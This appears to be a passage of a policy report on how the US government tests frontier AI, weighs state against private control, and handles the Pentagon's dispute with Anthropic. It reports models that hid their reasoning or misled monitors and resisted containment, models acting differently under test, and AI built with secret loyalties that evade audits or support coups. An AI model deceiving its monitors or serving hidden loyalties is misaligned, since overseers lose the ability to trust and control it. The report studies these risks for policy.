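Evidence on the first claim could arrive within a year or two, since testers already measure the gap and companies have begun to measure how much research AI does. CAISI could make its comparisons more useful by including models that American companies haven't released. Armed forces could test the second claim now by running exercises in which the two sides use models released seven months apart. The third claim will take the longest to settle. If a government waited for proof, its options might become much less effective, as they did in Sytsma's simulations.

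## Whether governments can see what their own companies build and act in time

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month American lead covered only models that companies had released. A government that doesn't know what its own developers have built can't judge well whether it needs a crash programme, a licensing law or a treaty. It also has to act before newer models make its knowledge out of date.

### What government testers can examine

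CAISI recently became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of the Commerce Department and can't require companies to provide models for testing. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023, also relies on companies' consent. In late 2024 the two bodies jointly tested one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model before release, checking how far they could help with biology, hacking and AI research, and how easily users could get round their safeguards. CAISSI has since worked with the data company Scale AI on a test of chemical risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

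The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can examine an unreleased version of Claude only if Anthropic agrees. Testers don't need permission to examine DeepSeek's models, because the company publishes the weights. American car regulators don't need a manufacturer's permission either, since they can buy a car from a dealer and crash-test it.

The US center CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If each specialist cost $250,000 a year with overheads, its budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Companies' capital spending on AI is roughly 100,000 times CAISSI's budget.

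The centre also lacks a permanent head. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. By August the centre had stopped publishing its test results, and members of Congress were asking why. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) says the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that the move could let politics influence the centre's findings, while others hoped it would bring the centre more money and attention.

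The June 2026 order gives a larger role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. The NSA and other agencies run a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before first releasing it to trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded laboratories, which already have secure premises and don't depend on AI companies for money, act as independent assessors.

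An independent assessor wouldn't fix the order's narrow scope. The test covers cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous mainly because it could automate AI research might not qualify. The 30-day period also ends at release, so a company that kept a model for its own use might never have to show it to anyone.

The government may know more than these arrangements suggest. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, which he doesn't name. If he is right, the unofficial licensing that LawAI described extends to models the public has never seen.

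### Models the public hasn't seen

Mills (2026) reported in Axios on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates described models that were difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it. The models didn't yet surpass people in virtually every field. Some employees wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

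These sources are anonymous, people who want to slow development have a reason to stress the danger, and nobody has published a measurement of the gap. But the gap is real at least in mathematics, because an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Anthropic's reply to Mills also gives governments a reason to watch more than releases: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

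To learn for itself what a company has built, a government would first have to know that the model exists. Developers could report when a large training run ends and when employees start using the model. Testers would then need the version that employees use, with the same tools and without the safeguards added for customers.

Officials would also need a lot of compute to test a model, because some abilities appear only when it works on a problem for a long time, and a short test might miss them. Since a model may behave differently when it detects a test, officials would also want to see records of its ordinary work and talk to the people who use it. Permanent inspectors, like those at nuclear plants, could gather this information.

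Someone in government would then have to put the information together. In September 2025 about 80 officials, researchers and industry figures discussed AGI at the US Capitol. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that panellists found the government's efforts fragmented and aimed mostly at existing AI. One resulting proposal was a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines intelligence from many agencies. The FRONTIER Act would provide some of the information through its quarterly reports on internal models, and the Super Intelligence Force plans its own reporting system.

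### How quickly governments act

Anthropic released four versions of Opus, then its most capable line of models, about 12 weeks apart between May 2025 and February 2026. The table uses that interval to show how many new models one developer might release while a government completes various tasks.

| Task | Time taken | Releases in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act, from the attacks of 11 September 2001 to signature | 45 days | Fewer than 1 |
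| Voluntary testing framework, from the June 2026 order to its deadline | 60 days | Fewer than 1 |
| US top-secret clearance, late 2024, average for the fastest 90 per cent of cases | About 8 months | 3 |
| California's 2025 frontier AI law, from introduction to signature | About 9 months | 3 |
| Federal rules, average of 16 that the Government Accountability Office studied in 2009 | About 4 years | 17 |
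| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement of its duties for the largest models | Over 5 years | 22 |

Creating new powers takes a government the longest, but it can use existing ones within days, as with the export controls on Anthropic's models. Congress can also pass laws quickly after a disaster, as it did with the Patriot Act, but by then the harm has happened, and members have little time to find mistakes in an emergency law.

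Even the framework, the fastest of the AI measures, may have missed its deadline. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) gives the deadline as 1 August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised the text sometime that month.

Slow security clearances are a less obvious obstacle. If CAISI hired a biologist today to work on classified tests, Anthropic might release three models before she was cleared to start. A government can prepare for this by clearing more people than it currently needs, including some who work at universities or AI companies.

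Governments also need more testers when developers release models more often. Suppose five developers each release a model every 12 weeks, or 84 days, and the government reviews each one for 30 days. An average of 5 × 30 / 84, or 1.8, models would be under review at any time. If each review took the 90 days in an earlier draft of the June order, the average would be 5.4, and each developer would have its next model ready before testers had finished with the last. Giving each model the same daily attention would then take about three times as many people.

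### The cryptography findings

Much of the encryption that protects banking and private messages relies on mathematical problems that no known method can solve in a reasonable time. VandeHei reports that from the summer of 2026 onwards, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISSI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on this mathematics. The companies hadn't broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough compute.

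The administration asked the companies to pause their cryptography research, according to VandeHei, who doesn't know whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results. The NSA wanted any further research limited to a small team that worked closely with the agency, according to a New York Times account summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

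On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) points out that the NSA, on its own, described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information the same day. Businesses trying to decide how urgently to replace their encryption therefore got two different assessments from the government.

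Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they wouldn't publish their methods. They announced no pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that a pause had been requested, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

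Whatever the NSA asked for, it learned of the weaknesses because the companies chose to report them. They had good reason to, since their own systems use the same encryption and their staff would have faced blame for any attack. A company that discovered its model could automate most AI research would have less reason to tell anyone, because the discovery would be commercially valuable and would invite regulation.

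Once the government knew, it also had to rely on the companies to cooperate. It could ask for a pause, but without someone inside each company it would have had trouble checking whether researchers had stopped. Checking a foreign laboratory would be harder still.

Early warning was valuable because the remedy, moving to newer standards, is slow. Those standards were designed to resist quantum computers. They rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. In 2022 the US government set a goal of moving its systems to such standards by 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving theirs in the first half of 2027.

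### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

A government might see the danger clearly and still be unable to act. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could make restraint much harder or impossible. Peter Barnett works at MIRI and uses its draft treaty as his model of restraint. He considers five of the developments almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible.

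He argues that restraint is much easier before somebody trains a dangerous model than afterwards. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which inspectors can find, but running the finished model may take only a few.

AI chips become harder to find as they spread. Most AI computing power is still in a few large data centres, but smuggling and ordinary sales are increasing the number of chips elsewhere. Even a small share of the world's stock could be enough for a secret training run, and better methods of training one model across many sites would make scattered chips more useful.

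Barnett also cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. The 16 H100 chips that MIRI's treaty would let anyone keep could perform about 5.5 × 10²² operations in 100 days, roughly 1,800 times fewer. Better algorithms would close that gap in just under seven years at the slow rate, or 22 months at the fast rate. Barnett classes this progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a better method.

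Releasing a dangerous model's weights would be just as permanent. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Keeping such a model private would help only partly, because developers make many copies during training and no known method would let a government prove to a rival that it had deleted them all. If the model could do AI research, tracking human researchers would no longer be enough to enforce limits on research.

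Barnett's broad definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any model that could substantially help to develop a directly harmful one, or that someone could modify to do so. Since Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, an official could reasonably argue that such models exist. Governments would then have already lost part of their time to act, and would have to monitor how companies run their models as well as how they train new ones.

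Nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips are too many, or what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it. Barnett therefore recommends acting before there is clear evidence, with steps that stop short of halting development:

- Find out where existing AI chips are, act against smuggling and fit new chips with location checks that users can't switch off.
- Encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips.
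- Keep the manufacture of chips and chipmaking equipment in a few countries.
- Pay for research into ways of telling what a chip is doing.
- Require developers to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, and protect whistleblowers.
- Exchange information with China, such as the locations of large data centres.

### The cost of acting too early

The Trump administration has given more weight to the danger of acting too soon. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) credits American leadership in AI partly to the country's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Officials postponed its signing in May because they feared the order would make the United States less competitive, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

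A rough calculation shows when an early start is worth its price. Suppose a government thinks the point of no return is equally likely to fall in any of the next ten years, so each year's delay in preparing adds 10 percentage points to the chance of being too late. Suppose too that there is a 5 per cent chance that it will one day need to restrain AI. If preparation costs *C* a year and the ability to restrain AI would then be worth *V*, starting a year earlier pays when

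0.1 × 0.05 × *V* > *C*

A programme costing $1 billion a year is justified if *V* exceeds $200 billion, which is small for a global catastrophe. At $50 billion a year, *V* has to exceed $10 trillion. The 5 per cent is a guess, and Kapoor and Narayanan would object to basing policy on it. But someone who thought 0.5 per cent more realistic could still justify the cheaper programme if the catastrophe would cost more than $2 trillion.

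Some of Barnett's steps would impose much larger burdens than others. Developers already know what chips and internal models they have, so reporting them would be a small burden as long as the government can keep the information secret. Talks with China and research on monitoring would also take few resources. But if small users had to rent chips, universities and start-ups would depend on a few cloud companies, some of which compete with them.

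Compulsory location checks could shut down a working data centre if they failed or somebody hacked them. Foreign buyers might also turn to Chinese chips that lack them. Chinese manufacturers would then have more money to expand, which would work against Barnett's aim of keeping production in a few countries.

Early restraint can also stop useful testing. If Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped testing their models' cryptographic skills a year earlier, they might not have found the weaknesses, and everyone else would have had less time to replace the encryption. A pause on developing attacks is easier to justify than a pause on testing what a model can do, although the cryptography case shows how closely the two can overlap.

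Barnett treats waiting as the choice governments can't undo, but restrictions can be hard to undo as well. American controls on encryption exports lasted for years after strong encryption was available abroad. Congress could reduce this risk by making the more expensive measures expire after two or three years unless it renewed them. It has less reason to put an end date on reporting requirements, because a president would need to know what American companies had built whether the goal was to win a race to AGI or to stop one.

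## Whether government control would make AGI safer

A government that developed AGI itself wouldn't have to rely on companies to tell it what they had built. Supporters of state control also say it would protect AGI better from spies and leave decisions to officials who answer to voters. Opponents expect the state to hide its mistakes, and they fear what a president could do with sole command of AGI.

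### Protecting the model weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND describes the weights as the crown jewels of a developer's work. The report grades a developer's defences from SL1 to SL5 according to the attackers they could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers | Rough resources behind one attack |
|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| **SL2** | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
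| **SL3** | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| **SL4** | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| **SL5** | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a report its chief executive co-wrote, lists 38 distinct methods of attack. The most capable states can plant an employee, tamper with equipment before it arrives, or use software flaws that nobody else knows about. A company has no intelligence service of its own to warn it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined state without government help.

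Commercial work also makes model weights harder to protect. One defence against theft is to limit how fast data can leave the building. A terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second, but about three months at one megabit per second. A secret government project could operate at the slower speed. A company could do so only for models it kept for its own use, because serving millions of customers from the same computers requires a faster connection.

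Companies don't usually say which level they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk from the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier laboratories were between SL2 and SL3, and that the most advanced might be starting on SL4. Anthropic and OpenAI have since tightened security around their strongest models, which may have raised their levels, but SL5 is probably still some way off. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the top level into a standard that companies can adopt. It adds that the laboratories' security teams want better protection but try not to slow development. A crash programme racing China would also be tempted to put speed before security.

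State projects leak too. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviets tested a close copy in 1949. In 2017 hackers attacked computers in about 150 countries with a tool that had leaked from the NSA. RAND's finding also supports government help, which doesn't require government ownership. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests that the government could provide strong security to several companies, or require them to pay for it themselves. The companies would probably accept the cost because there is so much money to be made from AGI.

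### One project or several

Forethought's note, which it describes as rough, compares a single Western project with several competing ones:

| Consideration | What a merger would change | Forethought's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Racing between Western developers** | No rival companies, though teams inside the project might still compete | Less racing, but perhaps not much less, because regulation could also restrain it |
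| **Racing with China** | Pooled chips could lengthen the American lead, but China might merge its laboratories too | Unclear |
| **Security** | Fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but a more tempting target | Unclear |
| **Concentration of power** | No competing project, less public access to the best AI and closer ties to the president | More concentrated, by a little or a lot |

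Aschenbrenner wanted a single project to spend part of its lead on safety work, but the size of that lead would depend on how China responded. Suppose American companies would reach AGI in 24 months and Chinese companies in 32. A merged American project might need only 16 months, and could then spend more than a year on safety and still finish first. But if China also merged its laboratories and cut its time by the same proportion, it would need about 21 months. The American lead would then be about five months instead of eight, leaving less time for safety work than if neither country had merged its laboratories.

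A merger might also slow American development through bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas. Whether this made anyone safer would again depend on whether China slowed down too. Forethought adds that pausing could be politically difficult even with a comfortable lead.

Merging AGI projects would leave fewer developers to make a fatal mistake. If five companies each had an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of their first AGI, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23 per cent. Similarly, if three companies with equally good models each had a 30 per cent chance of having their weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be about 66 per cent. Both figures overstate the benefit of merging. Companies use similar methods, so they would tend to make the same mistakes, and spies would put far more effort into stealing from a single project.

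Rivals also catch one another's mistakes, because they have the expertise to spot them and a reason to expose them. When OpenAI proposed limits based on perplexity, Kaplan explained within days how developers could get round them. In a secret national project, he would have been a colleague who needed permission to publish. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving each approach to alignment its own team, because nobody knows which will work. That would preserve some variety, but every team would still answer to the same leaders.

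Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It is very unsure of this, and warns that nobody should be very confident of the opposite view.

### Ruling without soldiers or officials

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. The plotters who tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

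Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a report for Forethought, argue that AI more capable than people could remove this obstacle, even in an established democracy. They describe three ways for a small group, or one person, to seize power:

- **Open loyalty:** a head of state or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Each replacement could look like an ordinary modernisation programme.
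- **Secret loyalty:** the leader of an AI project builds systems that secretly serve him. Military robots might pass every security test and then turn on the government that bought them.
- **Exclusive access:** a few senior people keep superhuman help with weapons, strategy, persuasion and hacking for themselves, and build up their power until they can stage a coup.

Nationalisation would make the second method harder for a chief executive, but it would make the first and third easier for a president, who would control both the armed forces and the only frontier laboratory. A private company that was the sole supplier of military AI would be dangerous too, so ownership may matter less than the number of independent suppliers.

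Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several parties, so that Congress and the courts, for example, could have AI as capable as the president's. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's systems and one company's products had a hidden loyalty, the other two thirds could still resist. Audits are a weaker safeguard, because a model trained to hide a loyalty would try to behave well during the audit.

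A single project could copy some of these protections. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. It would also consider barring the project from lobbying politicians, buying advertisements or investing in media companies. But leaders can reverse such policies, whereas a company that stops selling its best products loses customers to its competitors. Forethought has seen no plan that comes close to reliably making a project respect such limits once it had enormous power.

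### A state neither too weak nor too strong

Keeping power away from the state can also go too far. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) borrows Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor" in which free societies survive. The corridor lies between a "despotic Leviathan", a state that nobody can restrain, and an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern.

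AGI could push a society out of the corridor between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. No government today can hire enough people to read everyone's messages, but AGI could read them all if the government had enough chips. If AGI instead spread quickly to companies and private groups, they might become more capable than the police and the courts, and people might stop treating the state as legitimate.

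Bullock and colleagues examine how these dangers could arise from individual officials' decisions, the structure of government agencies and how citizens influence the state. For individual decisions, a benefits officer can make an exception for an unusual case or refuse an unlawful instruction, while an automated system may apply the same instruction to millions of people before anyone objects.

Better AI doesn't automatically make a government more competent, either. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in which a model identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist. The tax department was still slow and inconsistent in acting on the model's warnings because it had no clear process for handling them. Taking over an AI laboratory wouldn't solve this problem for a government.

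They recommend technology that protects privacy, human oversight with real influence on decisions, adaptable regulation, and new ways for citizens to take part in government. Their argument supports having a state that can stop a dangerous developer, and courts, legislators and companies that can resist the state. They give no way to measure how close a society is to either edge of the corridor, so people who agree with the framework could still disagree about nationalisation.

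### The Defense Department and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 showed how hard the US government can press a developer it doesn't own. The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Defense Department had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret facility clearance. In autumn 2025 the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told the company to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

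On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about a possible contract and said they were "very close".

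Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo that it wrote after taking two of the three actions at issue. Officials had warned of hidden back doors, but in court they conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Anthropic can't see, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. Lin struck down the designation under one of the laws and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

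The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other law. In April it declined to suspend the designation, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

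On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid its use in defence work.

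On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026) says in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The government has a serious argument. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty the armed forces shouldn't have to accept. Elected leaders have a better claim than a chief executive to decide how a country fights, and Amodei himself wrote that military decisions belong to the department. But the department could have addressed this concern by changing suppliers. Lin said it was free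 to do so, and Anthropic had offered to help.

A state-owned laboratory couldn't easily have refused Hegseth or sued him. Anthropic saw the documents behind its designation only after it went to court, so private ownership produced some of the public accountability that supporters of state control promise. But a company is a weak check on the government. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. Its two restrictions were only contract terms, and it couldn't see whether the military obeyed them. Anthropic says the designation has lost it billions of dollars in business. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the ruling exposes other American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

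Katsas's fear that a supplier might secretly shape a model's behaviour is close to what Davidson and colleagues call secret loyalty, which they would address with audits and several suppliers. Congress could settle the original disagreement by deciding when the military may use AI for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Those limits would bind every supplier, including a state laboratory, and wouldn't depend on one company's willingness to lose a contract.

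### Findings that would favour one form of control

Government hackers could test the security claim by trying to steal model weights from companies and from a comparable state facility. If the companies still couldn't stop them after several years of government help, but the state facility could, the case for state control would be much stronger. If companies reached SL5 with that help, the government would have little reason to take them over on security grounds.

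State control would look safer if developers kept producing models they couldn't contain and a legal order to stop didn't work on all of them at once. The case for it would also need signs that China wouldn't speed up in response to an American merger. Private control under law would look safer if licensing rules could make every domestic developer pause together, since that would provide the main benefit of a single project while keeping rivals who could criticise one another.

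Researchers could plant secret loyalties in some models and test whether independent auditors can find them. If the auditors nearly always succeeded, a single project would be less dangerous, provided that its leaders couldn't dismiss the auditors. Repeated failures would strengthen the case for several independent suppliers.

The courts will provide evidence on the abuse of power. If the full appeals court overturns the Pentagon's designation, companies will have more reason to believe the law protects them when they refuse a government demand. If the designation stands and other developers drop their restrictions to avoid the same treatment, private ownership will offer much less protection against a president than its defenders expect.

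## Which advice governments have taken and which they have refused

While the courts decide how far the Pentagon can go in punishing a developer, Congress and the White House have been choosing among analysts' strategies. It is often hard to tell whether advice caused a decision, because officials can reach the same conclusion for their own reasons. Legislators who copy a proposal's wording have probably taken its advice, but a later decision that only resembles a proposal is much weaker evidence of influence.

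### The 2024 call for an AGI programme

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission listed a "Manhattan Project-like program" first among its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *questions unasked and unanswered* that Washington respects the commission, and that every AI policy researcher's phone lit up at once because of this recommendation.

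Three months later, Axios (2025) interviewed two commissioners who were still promoting the report to lawmakers and officials. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the programme, said the government would work through contracts with AI companies, as it had with industry during the Apollo programme. When Axios asked about loss of control, he acknowledged risks but mainly said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, worried more about American complacency.

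Two years after the recommendation, Congress still hasn't created the programme, though the Trump administration has done several things that resemble parts of it. The order that launched the Genesis Mission compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, a comparison the commissioners had also used. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission's 278 projects, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. But the mission uses AI to speed up scientific research, whereas the commissioners wanted a race to AGI itself. The mission's budget is also only about 2 per cent of one year's spending at the Apollo rate.

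The Pentagon's contracts are a closer match to the commission's advice. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their models on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The commissioners had asked for broad contracts with such companies to fund the development of AGI, whereas the Pentagon was buying models for its forces to use. It would have had reason to do that even without the commission.

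Ball joined the White House in 2025 and helped draft the AI Action Plan, which supports private developers and creates no AGI programme. The administration therefore knew about the recommendation and chose a different strategy. That choice was probably easier because companies were already spending more than the government was likely to offer.

### From a senator's bill to section 1535

Congress has been more receptive to the idea that the Pentagon should prepare for AGI whoever builds it. Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, chaired the Senate subcommittee that heard Mitre testify about AGI in March 2025. In July Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee in the Defense Department. He had heard the case for planning by then, although this doesn't prove that Mitre gave him the idea.

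In December 2025 a similar committee became law in the annual defence act, under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025). Both texts make the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chairs. They set the same dates and list nearly the same technologies for the committee to study, down to neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain. The drafters of section 1535 almost certainly worked from Rounds's bill, but they made some important changes:

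| | Rounds's bill | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| **Systems covered** | AGI, defined as AI that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or achieve AGI, which it doesn't define |
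| **Risk** | Ethical and policy guardrails | A policy on reducing risk, technical guardrails and ways for people to override AI |
| **Money** | New funding methods, such as purchase commitments and loan guarantees | An estimate of the resources needed |
| **Meetings** | No minimum | At least one every three months |

The final text focuses more on control and less on financing. It also lets the committee work without first defining AGI. But a model no longer fits the description "more advanced than any existing" systems once somebody has built it, so the committee will have to decide whether its policy still applies to a system that the Pentagon can buy.

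The law gives the committee six tasks:

- Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI beyond today's systems, and for reducing its risks.
- Forecast how technologies that could lead to AGI will develop.
- Assess how adversaries might use AI, including any attempt to build AGI.
- Work out how advanced AI in military networks would affect commanders.
- Produce a strategy for adopting advanced AI, with guardrails, costs and measurable goals.
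- Develop defences against an adversary's use of advanced AI.

The deputy secretary must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee lasts until the end of that year.

The Pentagon had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026. *The NDAA*, an analysis for LawAI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), found no public sign as of 30 June that it had done so or that the committee had met. The law doesn't require an announcement, so the committee may have met in private. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked Hegseth for a briefing within 60 days on the department's plans.

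Even if the committee started promptly, it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. The law gives it no staff or budget of its own, and its members already have some of the most demanding jobs in the department. Basumallik and colleagues worry that the members will delegate the work to subordinates, who could write an acceptable report while avoiding the hardest disagreements. They argue that Congress should keep asking questions through 2027, when the committee will have time to put its policies into practice but no further deadline.

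The same act requires the Pentagon to create a team to assess the AI models it uses. The team has until June 2027 to write its method and until January 2028 to assess the major systems. If Anthropic kept releasing an Opus model every 12 weeks, it would release about nine between the act's passage and the second deadline. The act counts a system as major only if it has at least 500 users a year in the department, and it excludes systems still in research or testing. The Pentagon would therefore not be required to assess an early AGI that 50 officers were trying out.

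Hegseth's priorities may matter more than either body. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A committee that recommended slower adoption would have to persuade a secretary who had already rejected the main argument for it.

### What Foster and Lieu heard

In a discussion with House Democrats Bill Foster and Ted Lieu at the Capitol in September 2025, experts gave very different advice from the commission's. The Federation of American Scientists reported the following January that panellists thought a Manhattan Project for AI would be infeasible and might be counterproductive, because AI research is international, fairly open and mostly private.

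The panellists preferred to define AGI by what it could do. One described it as millions of programmers limited only by compute. Another said it would "automate the process of automation" by speeding up AI research, and a third was more concerned with "deception machines" that would leave governments unsure what was true. The first definition suggests that officials should track compute and the second that they should track research inside companies, while the third would make the reliability of their intelligence reports the main problem.

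The panellists also questioned whether states were racing. They thought competition between companies was driving development and governments were mostly reacting. They distinguished escalation over AI, such as an attack to stop a rival's project, from escalation through AI, such as a crisis that worsens because commanders rely on automated advice. A government could avoid racing to AGI and still face the second kind of escalation.

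Some of the policy options in the report resemble later government decisions:

| Option | Closest government action | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| Define dangerous capabilities and watch for signs of them | Section 1535's forecasts | Close, but Rounds introduced his bill before the meeting |
| Test advanced models independently | The June 2026 order's classified tests | Partial, since the tests cover cyber capabilities |
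| Give companies a trusted way to report incidents | The Super Intelligence Force's planned reporting system | Partial, since companies may fear punishment |
| Create a permanent centre to coordinate the government's work | The Super Intelligence Force | Weak, since the Force has no budget |

None of these matches shows that the meeting influenced anyone. The participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so outsiders can't tell which arguments Foster or Lieu accepted.

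### From "hoax" to guardrails

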